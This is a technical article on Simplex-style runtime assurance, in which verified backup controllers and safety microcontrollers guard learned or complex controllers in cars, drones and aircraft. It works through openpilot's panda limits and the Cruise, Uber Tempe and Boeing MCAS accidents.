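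A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The switch can still let a doubtful command through as long as the backup could recover from the result. The same reasoning applies when a person gives the commands. Sha's example is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the pump safely, so the rest of the system has to prevent an overdose.

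Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose flight software has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Trust in the secondary controller comes from more than 25 years of service rather than from a proof. In Sha's view, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

A Simplex design must also keep faults in the main controller from corrupting the backup or the switch, and it must ensure that the backup always runs on time. For example, if both controllers share a processor, a main controller stuck in an endless loop must not delay the backup.

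### Sha's reliability model

Many engineers would expect three independently written versions of a complex controller to be safer than one. In a 2001 article, Sha used a formula to argue that a simple backup is a better use of the same effort. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises the three assumptions behind it: complexity causes faults, the last faults are much harder to remove than the first, and every project has a limited budget. A simple formula that fits them is

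*R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *R*(*t*) is the probability of no failure during time *t*, *C* is the software's complexity, *E* is the effort spent developing and checking it, and *k* is a constant. The failure rate is *kC*/*E*, so doubling the complexity doubles the rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, uses the example of a controller that fails once in ten years on average and a backup that is a tenth as complex. The table applies the formula to one year of operation, with the same total effort for every arrangement.

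| Arrangement | Probability of no system failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One complex controller | 90.5% |
| Three complex versions that vote | 83.3% |
| Three complex versions, with a perfect test to pick one that works | 98.3% |
| One complex controller and one simple backup, half the effort each | 99.6% |

Voting does worst because each version gets a third of the effort and so fails three times as often, and the system fails if any two versions do. The perfect test helps a lot because the system then fails only if all three versions do. The simple backup does even better, with only two versions.

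Neither Foo nor the Illinois lecture supports the formula with failure data, and other formulas would also fit the three assumptions. However, the result doesn't depend heavily on the exact formula. If the failure rate rose only with the square root of complexity, the backup would be about three times as likely to fail, but the last arrangement would still reach 98.9%.

The result depends much more on whether the two controllers fail independently. If 5% of the main controller's failures come from a bad sensor that also disables the backup, the system's probability of failure in a year rises from 0.36% to 1.2%. A switch that misses one failure in 20 has the same effect. Sharing a sensor can therefore cancel most of the benefit of further improving the backup.

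The model also implies that developers can't achieve very low failure rates through effort alone. One failure in ten years is about one in 88,000 hours. To reach aviation's one in a billion hours, the developer of the complex controller would need about 11,000 times the effort. Sha avoids this problem by counting only residual complexity, the part that still needs checking. A program that engineers have fully verified and can use unchanged has a residual complexity of zero, so in the model it never fails. A real proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the errors in the collision-avoidance table for crewed aircraft show that a specification can be wrong.

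The blog post *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) accepts that a simple program is more likely to be correct but argues that whole systems become more reliable by adding features that make them more complex. Simplex fits this description, since it adds a second controller and a switch to a system that could run without them. But Sha's argument only requires simplicity in the parts that have to work when the main controller fails.

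### When to hand over

The switch has to happen while the backup can still bring the system to safety. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, engineers can work out the latest safe moment from its speed *v*, the delay *t* before the backup's brakes take effect, and the backup's deceleration *b*.

1. During the delay, the car continues at speed *v* and covers *v* · *t*.
2. Braking to a stop takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car covers another *v*²/(2*b*).
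3. The switch must therefore hand over when the distance to the lorry falls to

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*²/(2*b*) + margin

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of 0.3 s, the car covers 6 m before it starts to slow down. A backup that brakes at 6 m/s² needs another 33 m, so the switch must act at least 39 m before the point where the car has to stop. If the backup brakes at only 3 m/s², braking takes 67 m and the total rises to 73 m.

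The margin covers whatever the formula leaves out. For example, if the main controller is accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the switch acts, the car is travelling at 20.9 m/s by the time the brakes take effect. This adds about 3 m with the stronger backup and 6 m with the weaker one. The time between checks and errors in the measured distance add more.

A weak backup limits what the main controller can do, however capable it is. Suppose the main controller plans to change lanes 50 m before the lorry, which is reasonable at this speed. It can do so with the stronger backup, but with the weaker one, the switch will have started braking 23 m earlier. A weak backup also limits speed. The last column below gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop if its sensors detect a stationary object at 50 m.

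| Backup's braking | Handover distance at 20 m/s | Highest speed with 50 m of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 31 m | 26.0 m/s (94 km/h) |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 22.8 m/s (82 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | 73 m | 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) |

The value of *b* has to hold in the worst road conditions in the input region. If the region includes wet roads, the main controller loses as much room on dry roads as on wet ones, unless the switch can reliably tell the two apart.

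A more sophisticated backup that could change lanes would shorten the handover distance. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it would cross a 3.5 m lane in about 1.9 s, so the handover distance would be about 43 m even with the weaker brakes. But the backup would also have to confirm that the next lane was free, so engineers would have to verify more and rely on more sensors.

The handover distance generalizes to the recoverable region, the set of all states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. Foo describes how engineers can find a large part of this region for machines with simple equations of motion, using a Lyapunov function like the one in the steering example. They look for the largest ellipsoid that lies within the machine's limits and that the machine never leaves under the backup's control. The switch hands control to the backup at the edge of this ellipsoid. Where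 no precise model exists, as in many chemical plants, engineers may have to map the region by experiment. Hobbs and colleagues describe another option, in which the computer simulates the backup from the machine's current state and checks that it would keep the machine safe.

### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex design, once the backup took over, the main controller stayed off until someone switched it on again. That is acceptable when faults are rare, but a delivery robot isn't much use if its first mistake stops it until someone intervenes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the main controller and a way to retrain it while the backup is in charge.

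The main example was a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting any of 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, braking at 1.6 m/s², it needed 0.2 m to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 m and 1 cm for gaps between its sensors gave a full-speed threshold of 0.41 m. The backup took over if the neural network's next command would bring the rover within that distance of an obstacle. It stopped the rover, turned it in a safe direction and drove until every obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. Then the neural network took over again. The gap between 0.41 m and 0.81 m prevented control from passing rapidly back and forth.

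While the backup drove, the network kept proposing commands, and a simulator tested each one a step ahead. Retraining heavily penalised the network for any command that would have caused another handover. After about 71,000 retraining updates, Phan and colleagues ran the original and retrained networks without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points, ending each run at the first command that would have triggered a handover.

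| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have needed the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million more steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the network had just gone wrong. But the obstacles were in the same positions throughout, so the table may overstate the gain for obstacles in new positions.

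A controller trained behind a safety filter may not learn to avoid unsafe commands. In a pendulum-balancing test, when the filter replaced each unsafe command and the network learned from the replacement, the network later gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs because the filter had hidden its mistakes during training. When the network instead learned from its own unsafe commands and was penalized for them, it gave none.

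If the main controller retrains in service, the safety proof still holds because it depends only on the switch and the backup. However, earlier records are no longer a reliable guide to how often the backup will have to act.

### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying a backup in advance is hard for machines with complicated motion, and an aircraft can't just stop. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, leave the backup unverified too and check each of its plans before relying on it. Each cycle has four steps:

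1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and then tries to reach a state in which the machine can safely remain.
3. The switch simulates the plan. If every state is safe, including the final one, it stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the previous plan, which has already passed. To always have a safe plan, the system needs only a safe initial plan, an accurate simulation, and a correct switch.

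Mehmood and colleagues tested this on groups of simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards each other. Their starting plan was to fly in separate circles forever. The backup used early neural networks for ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system, although these were designed for encounters between two aircraft. The switch required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
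|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex allowed much more direct routes because it intervened only as much as the limit required. The 15 aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

With 15 aircraft, the closest pair was only half a foot outside the limit. This was enough in a simulation where the switch knew every aircraft's exact position and future motion. Real position errors would use up that half foot, so engineers would need a larger limit or a check that covers a range of possible positions. Mehmood and colleagues ran such a check for seven simple robots in about 2 ms.

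Computing time is a bigger obstacle for the aircraft. The software chose a new command every two seconds, and the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a plan covers 60 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft, simulating them one after another takes about 16 seconds. Faster code or a separate processor for each aircraft could probably reduce this to under two seconds, but the published version would often have followed outdated plans.

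### A guard extracted from the network

A developer can also distill the backup from the main controller. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network for each of 15 control tasks and extracted a short program that roughly imitated the network. For a pendulum, the first version of the program was one line that multiplied the angle by −12.05 and the rate of turn by −5.87 and added the results.

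A solver then looked for a region that contained every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the machine would never leave while the program controlled it. If the solver couldn't find one, the tool searched for another program to cover the remaining states and joined the programs with "if" statements. In operation, the network controlled the machine as long as its next command would keep the machine in the region. Otherwise, the program gave the command.

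Each test consisted of 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. Five of the harder tasks show the range of results. The last two columns give the average number of steps the machine took to settle, so lower is better.

| Task | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the program | Extra computing time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
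| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The guard prevented every failure and added a median of about 5% to computing time across all 15 tasks. The program alone would have performed much worse than the guarded network. In the self-driving task, it took 3.5 times as many steps, although engineers had proved it equally safe. These are some of the clearest figures for what a developer gives up by keeping only the small verified controller.

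The oscillator was the exception on computing time because its network was poor and needed constant correction. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. A guard can make a bad network safe, but the simple program then controls the system much of the time.

The network also helped produce the program. In a version of the pendulum task with a tight limit on force, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly failed to train a one-line program directly, but quickly found one by training it to imitate the network. They could also adapt a frozen network to new conditions by replacing only its guard. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. In under ten minutes, less than half the time needed to train such a network, they produced a new guard that prevented these failures.

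The tasks had at most 18 variables, and all came with equations of motion. The lane-keeping network received numbers such as the car's offset, so the proof doesn't cover errors in a camera's measurement of that offset. The table entries that Damour and colleagues kept for ACAS Xu work similarly to these guards, but the full ACAS Xu table already existed, so nobody had to extract it.

### Recent work on run-time checks

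Since 2025, researchers have left more of the proof to be done while the machine runs, as in Black-Box Simplex. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, start from a barrier function, a formula whose value is negative in every unsafe state and can't go from positive to negative while the machine follows its controller. Developers often train a neural network to serve as this formula. They then have to prove that it works in every state, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

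The machine will visit only a tiny share of its possible states, so the method checks the formula only a short time ahead. If the monitor observes the machine every *ε* seconds and a fail-safe response needs *h* seconds, each check has to cover the next 2*ε* + *h* seconds and finish within *ε*. For a car that takes 3.3 s to stop, a monitor that runs ten times a second would need to check 3.5 s ahead in less than 0.1 s. The check has to include every path the car could take in that time, but these paths cover far fewer states than the full set.

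Henzinger and colleagues applied this to a satellite approaching another spacecraft, in a case study rather than an actual flight, and report that it caught violations with little extra computing. The method moves part of the risk from development to operation. A fault that a full proof would have revealed during development instead triggers the fail-safe response in orbit, so safety depends on that response working.

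Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for general models in vehicles and drones, with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't report tests of such a vehicle. The general model would help turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and positions, which the monitor would check against safety rules. But Zheng and colleagues warn that errors in perception carry over into the list. If the lorry is missing from the list, the monitor calculates the distance to the next listed object and leaves the main controller in charge. A separate radar would help if it detected the lorry.

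The strongest evidence from real flight is older and involves human pilots. The F-16 system that saved the unconscious student in 2016 entered service in late 2014.

### When the backup action is harmful

Every Simplex proof assumes that the designers know a safe action for each state in the recoverable region. For Phan and colleagues' rover, that action was braking. They also tested an artificial pancreas, where the backup could turn off the insulin pump but not undo a dose, so the switch had to predict each dose's effect before allowing it. Turning off the pump is safe only for a while, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within a day.

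For a self-driving car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a plan that steers the car to the side of the road and stops it. A similar maneuver injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

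Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent carried out the technical analysis. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact. One of the taxi's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't identify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this.

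The pull-over was part of Cruise's own driving software, not a verified Simplex backup, but the crash still tested the assumption behind such backups. Slowly leaving the traffic lane is sensible for a car that has been hit from the side, but it was harmful here because the software's description of the situation left out the person under the car. A Simplex switch using the same description would have allowed the plan, and so would a simulation like those Black-Box Simplex runs.

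The fault would have been hard to find by testing. In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a test fleet would have to drive 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the situation at least once. Engineers could have tested the situation in simulation only if someone had thought of it.

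Staying put isn't always safe either. If a person is trapped after one collision in 1,000 and the car fails to detect half of these cases, pulling over will drag someone once in 2,000 collisions. The car should stay in its lane on a city street if doing so causes a second serious crash only once in 10,000 collisions. On a motorway, where the rate might be one in 100, it should pull over. To make this choice, a backup controller has to identify the kind of road it is on and use an accurate estimate of how often the car fails to detect a trapped person.

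## Using a microcontroller as the final check

A backup controller that has to tell a motorway from a city street, or detect a person under the car, needs perception of its own, which makes it hard to verify. A simpler backstop is a program that fits on a microcontroller, compares each command with fixed limits, blocks any command that exceeds them and leaves everything else to a human driver.

Openpilot, driver-assistance software from the US company comma.ai, is a useful example because its code and safety documents are public. The company lists more than 325 supported vehicles (*openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, 2026). Openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A neural network on the main computer works out a path from camera images, and other software turns the path into commands. These commands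 reach the car only through the STM32 microcontroller on the panda board, which connects to the CAN bus, the network that links the car's built-in computers.

### The program on the panda board

In its current *Safety* document, comma.ai sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Panda enforces them in four steps:

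1. At power-up, panda starts in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing to the car. The main computer then selects the safety mode for that make of car.
2. Panda reads the car's own messages about speed, the brake pedal and cruise control, and checks them for signs of corruption.
3. When the driver switches on cruise control, panda sets a variable called "controls_allowed" to true. Braking or cancelling cruise control sets it to false.
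4. While the variable is false, panda blocks commands to steer, accelerate or brake. While it is true, panda passes on commands within the limits for that car and blocks the others.

Even such a short list of rules can change. Pressing the accelerator pedal also used to cancel control, and many people who published modified versions of openpilot removed the two lines of code responsible. The company later added an official option that lets openpilot keep steering while the driver accelerates. With this option on, Panda blocks all acceleration and braking commands from the main computer until the driver releases the pedal.

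The limits differ between makes, because cars accept different kinds of command. Many take a steering torque, but some Fords take a curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. Panda has used these limits for Fords on which openpilot controls both steering and speed:

| Quantity | Limit | Practical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration command | −3.5 to 2.0 m/s² | Braking to a stop from 30 m/s takes at least 129 m |
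| Commanded curvature | 0.02 per metre | No bend tighter than a 50 m radius |
| Gap between commanded and measured curvature, above 10 m/s | 0.002 per metre | 1.8 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration at 30 m/s |
| Increase in curvature per message, at 25 m/s or more | 0.0001 per metre | 0.09 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration at 30 m/s |
| Gap between two speed readings | 2 m/s | Larger gaps set "controls_allowed" to false |

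The second limit would be far too loose at high speed by itself. A bend with a 50 m radius is reasonable at 10 m/s, but at 30 m/s it would require 18 m/s² of sideways acceleration, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The third and fourth limits therefore restrict how far and how fast a command can depart from the car's present path. Both require the car's speed, so panda compares two readings of it.

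Panda blocks a command that exceeds its limits instead of clamping it. The main computer has to keep its commands within the same limits, or the car will stop receiving them.

### How fast the car can leave its lane

The steering limits allow the car to move 1 m sideways in no less than 0.9 seconds at full actuation, according to comma.ai. If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, the car moves a distance *d* = *at*²/2 in time *t*, so

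*a* = 2*d*/*t*² = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

This is an equivalent constant value, and the peak can be higher. The company takes its steering limit from an ISO standard for lane-keeping systems, *Intelligent transport systems*, which gives example maximums of 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for how fast it builds up. A 1 m shift would take 0.82 s at a constant 3 m/s² and 1.10 s with the gradual build-up. The company's figure lies between these two times.

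The table shows how far a full-strength steering error, at 2.5 m/s², moves the vehicle in the time it takes the driver to notice and respond.

| Driver's response time | Sideways movement | Sideways speed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.9 s | 1.0 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m | 3.7 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 7.7 m | 6.2 m/s |

The lane-keeping car in the earlier examples has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this error would put it over the line in 0.83 s. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel may respond in time, but one looking at a phone almost certainly won't. The limits can't be much tighter because the car needs about 2.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow a 364 m bend at 30 m/s.

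Blocking commands can also move the car out of its lane. At 30 m/s on a bend with a 500 m radius, a car that suddenly went straight would cross the line in just under a second. The driver would have somewhat longer in practice because the wheels don't straighten instantly. In its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai argues that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system, but it is safe only if the driver is ready to steer.

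### Replacing the neural network

The main advantage of this design is that the limits don't depend on what produced the command. In the same post, comma.ai claims that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network" and invites developers to change the models, provided they leave panda and the driver monitoring alone. Functional safety here means protection against harm from faults in the electronics and software, and doesn't include the quality of the driving.

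The company has used this freedom heavily. *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describes a driving model trained entirely in a learned simulator, a two-billion-weight network that generates video of what would happen after each steering or speed command. The large network is also the teacher for a much smaller driving network, in a process much like DAgger, and only the small network goes into the car.

Earlier versions had learned to exploit flaws in a hand-written simulator, so the change removed one source of error and may have introduced others. A developer would normally have to examine the new network closely before claiming that its steering errors stay within a safe range. With panda, the limit on a full-strength error is the same for the old network, the new one, and the billion-weight model that comma.ai has since announced. That model has 30 times as many weights as the one on comma.ai's standard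 device and runs on a desktop graphics card in the passenger footwell.

However, openpilot relies on another neural network to check that the driver is paying attention. That network uses a camera image to estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open. If it fails to detect that the driver is asleep, panda still provides its 0.9 seconds, but the driver is not awake to use them.

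To train its newest monitoring network to detect phone use, the company asked a general vision-language model whether the driver in each image was using a phone, then used the probability of a "yes" as the training target. On 71 devices, drivers used their phones noticeably less with openpilot engaged after the update than before it. The comparison had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

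A better driving network can also weaken the safety argument, even if panda is unchanged. If drivers go from correcting the network every ten minutes to correcting it every ten hours, they may well stop paying attention. After such an update, the developer can reuse the argument about steering limits but has to measure driver attention again.

### Harmful commands within the limits

Panda receives no camera images, so it can't check whether a permitted command suits the road. Suppose the network mistakes a shadow for a lane line and steers with 0.3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about an eighth of the limit. At 30 m/s, a car with a concrete barrier 2 m to its side would reach the barrier in 3.7 s, after travelling 110 m. Each command along the way would pass every check in the table.

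Missing commands are a similar problem. If the network fails to detect a stationary lorry, it sends no braking command, and panda has nothing to block. The braking limit also prevents openpilot from stopping as hard as the car can. From 30 m/s, it needs over 50 m more to stop than a car that brakes at 6 m/s². But the same limit prevents the network from braking at full strength in front of following traffic when it detects an obstacle that isn't there. Emergency braking has to come from the driver or the car's own system.

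The limits also work only if the car interprets the commands as intended. An electric steering motor can produce more torque than a driver can resist, so carmakers reduce the permitted torque as speed rises. Some experimenters bypassed this restriction by sending the steering system a false speed, so that a car on the motorway appeared to be parking at 5 mph. The company tested the same method in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip and concluded that no external microcontroller could make it safe, partly because the steering-angle sensor wasn't reliable enough for such a check. Openpilot therefore uses only the commands that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, so the steering system's own limits still apply in addition to the microcontroller's.

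### Coding rules and tests

In *Welcome to panda*, comma.ai identifies the chip as an STM32H725 and describes the checks on its software. The code has to follow MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that ban or restrict error-prone features of the C programming language. One rule forbids functions from calling themselves, which makes it easier to work out how much memory a program can need. An analysis tool looks for violations, and the compiler rejects any code that triggers a warning. comma.ai also tests the software on real boards, including by sending messages and measuring delays.

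The safety rules for each make of car are in a separate code library. According to its guide, *opendbc*, comma.ai tests the rules for every supported variant and requires the tests to run every line of the safety code. Running a line doesn't show that it is correct. If a programmer types an acceleration limit of 20 m/s² instead of 2, a test that commands 1 m/s² will run the faulty line and pass.

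Mutation testing looks for such gaps by deliberately introducing small faults, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and running the tests after each change. If every test still passes, the tests cannot detect that fault. The company's original mutation testing tool took 45 minutes, and its replacement takes 30 seconds. The company also cut the time for the safety tests by 31% by testing mainly around each limit instead of across wide ranges of values. This is reasonable for simple comparisons, because a command of 1.9 m/s² and one of 0.5 m/s² follow the same path through the program. It needs more care where the limit varies with speed.

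These methods suit a program that mostly compares numbers with limits, and engineers would struggle to apply them to the driving network. The methods don't provide a formal proof or a calculated worst-case execution time, and they can't show that 2.0 m/s² was the right limit. The company follows guidelines from ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, but it offers no warranty that openpilot is fit for any purpose.

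### The failsafe processor in Pixhawk autopilots

Pixhawk is a family of open-hardware autopilot boards for drones. The *Pixhawk 1 Flight Controller* guide lists a main processor and a separate failsafe chip, which is a 24 MHz STM32F100 with 8 KB of memory. A newer board, described in PX4's *Holybro Pixhawk 6X (FMUv6X)*, still has an STM32F100 alongside its 480 MHz main processor.

If the small chip detects that the main processor has stopped responding, it can pass the pilot's stick movements straight to the control surfaces of a fixed-wing aircraft. Unlike panda, it doesn't judge the main processor's commands, so it won't intervene if the autopilot keeps running and flies the aircraft into a hill. The pilot must also be in radio range and able to fly by hand. This fallback is of little use on a four-rotor drone, because a person can't make the continual small corrections fast enough to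 keep it level.

Having the chip on the board doesn't mean the response will work. In an old forum thread, *Failsafe in case of an FMU crash for an Airplane*, a user reported simulating a crash of the main processor. The chip took over correctly and most control surfaces followed the sticks, but the right aileron, which helps the aircraft roll, did not. In another old thread, *Help Understanding the Code*, a developer of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program that also runs on Pixhawk, said the program didn't yet use the chip's failsafe function. Neither post describes the current software, but a list of components wouldn't have revealed either problem.

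The drone maker ModalAI reverses the roles. Its *voxl sdk software safety* describes running the PX4 flight controller on a dedicated processor at all times, while cameras, computer vision and autonomous functions run on another. If the vision software crashes, the flight controller keeps the drone in the air using its own flight modes. A lost input is easy to detect, but the flight controller may act on one that arrives on time and puts an obstacle in the wrong place, since that error is much harder to detect.

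### Safety microcontrollers in production cars

Carmakers also put microcontrollers beside more powerful processors. For example, the driver-assistance computer that Audi introduced in its 2017 A8 combined processors from Nvidia and Mobileye with an Infineon AURIX microcontroller.

AURIX chips include pairs of processor cores in lockstep, meaning both run the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. A difference reveals a hardware fault, such as a damaged transistor or a bit flipped by radiation. The chip can then restart or send an error signal that triggers other electronics to switch off the outputs. Lockstep doesn't detect programming errors, because both cores carry out the same wrong instruction.

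The microcontroller can monitor the larger computer with a watchdog, a timer that the computer has to reset at regular intervals. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out. MoreTorque, which makes aftermarket steering electronics, lists a 32 ms watchdog on its own microcontroller in *Achieving Functional Safety*. A car at 30 m/s travels about 1 m in that time. A basic watchdog shows only that some part of the program is still running. A stricter version sends the computer a number to use in a set calculation and checks the answer, so it also detects some cases where the computer is running but calculating wrongly.

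The microcontroller can also check whether messages are recent, in the right order and within plausible limits. When a check fails in a Level 2 car, the microcontroller can switch off the assistance and sound an alarm. In a car without a driver, it can decide when to hand over control, but another computer usually has to bring the car to a safe stop.

### Checking that the backstop is independent

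ISO 26262 lets developers apply less demanding requirements to a complex component if a separate component enforces the safety requirement, but only if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sponsored a functional-safety study that applies this standard to a generic lane-centring system, which gives assessors a public example for this kind of function. The table lists the main questions about independence.

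| Question | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have its own power? | One failed supply stops both computers | Pixhawk 1 can switch between power inputs |
| Does it have its own clock? | The program stops along with the timer that should detect the failure | MoreTorque lists a clock monitor and a backup oscillator |
| Does it have its own sensors? | Both computers believe the same wrong reading | Pixhawk 6X puts its motion sensors on separate buses with separate power control |
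| Can the main computer reprogram it? | A fault or an attacker removes the limits | Panda accepts new firmware, and its developers can build versions without limits |
| Can the main computer disable it or change its settings? | The right program enforces the wrong limits | The main computer selects panda's safety mode |
| Does it get tested in service? | It fails unnoticed and isn't there when needed | MoreTorque's chip tests its memory at every restart |

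Panda has its own processor and program, and release versions of its firmware exclude the mode that permits every message. But in comma.ai's newer devices it shares a housing with the main computer, and both draw power from the car's battery. If the power fails, commands stop and the driver has to steer, which a Level 2 system relies on the driver being able to do. Panda also reads the brake pedal's state from messages on the car's network, so its most important rule depends on those messages being correct.

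Owners can also change the firmware. The company's rules for modified versions require developers who alter the safety code to keep the full set of tests and pass them. The company bans anyone who breaks its rules from using its servers. This discourages tampering but doesn't physically prevent it. A carmaker would normally use cryptographic signatures so that the chip accepts only approved firmware.

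Testing in service matters because a backstop may have nothing to do for years. Suppose it fails silently at a rate *λ* of once in 100,000 hours, and a test every *T* hours would reveal the failure. If *λT* is small, the average probability that the backstop is out of action is about

*λT*/2

Testing the final check at the start of every one-hour journey, instead of never testing it in a car's 5,000-hour life, reduces the chance that it has failed unnoticed from 1 in 40 to 1 in 200,000. The test has to cover the whole response, including the relay or valve that cuts off the command. A test that checked only whether the chip had detected the crash would have missed the Pixhawk user's aileron fault.

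### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its computer was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report. Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at about 20 m/s. The stronger backup in the earlier braking example could stop from that speed in 39 m. But the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 s before impact but waited one second before responding,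 a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

Uber told investigators that it switched off the Volvo functions because its own radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and could interfere with it. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Uber could solve both engineering problems, and after the crash it changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but even much worse results would have been better than the actual impact at 39 mph.

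The car therefore had a backstop that was independent of Uber's software and could probably have saved her life, but it was off. Panda has a rule against one version of this mistake. On Fords where openpilot controls the speed, one message includes a setting that would make the brakes ignore the car's own emergency-braking requests. Panda blocks any message that uses this setting, even while "controls_allowed" is true.

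As in openpilot, the remaining protection in the Uber car was a driver with little to do. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber for not guarding against the inattention that automation encourages.

### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a short, fixed function on the 737 MAX, with no learned model. It made the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was unusually high relative to the oncoming air. If the angle reading from a sensor on the side of the nose was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, and it would have responded the same way to the same inputs every time.

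On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. The aircraft's MCAS flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after the pilots trimmed it back up. Indonesian investigators found that the crew eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators reported that shortly after take-off the left sensor showed 74.5° while the right one showed about 15°. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

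The limit on MCAS's output was also inadequate. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5° at low speed, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, and its software did not suitably limit the total movement. A car's steering limit would have the same flaw if it kept each change small but allowed the changes to add up indefinitely.

Boeing had relied on pilots as the final safeguard. The NTSB found that Boeing tested their response to an unintended activation in a simulator but left out the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The real crews had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms. An assessor who examined only the function's logic could have confirmed that it worked as specified, because the errors were in the specification and in the assumptions about sensors and people.

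Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they differed by more than 5.5°. MCAS could activate only once each time the angle became too large, and pilots had to be able to overpower it with the control column alone. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which reading is wrong, so this solution works only because the 737 MAX can fly safely without MCAS. Panda can likewise withdraw control when two speed readings disagree because a driver is there to steer. A machine that can't safely switch the function off needs a third independent reading or another way to decide which of the two to trust.

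## Keeping the large model in the loop

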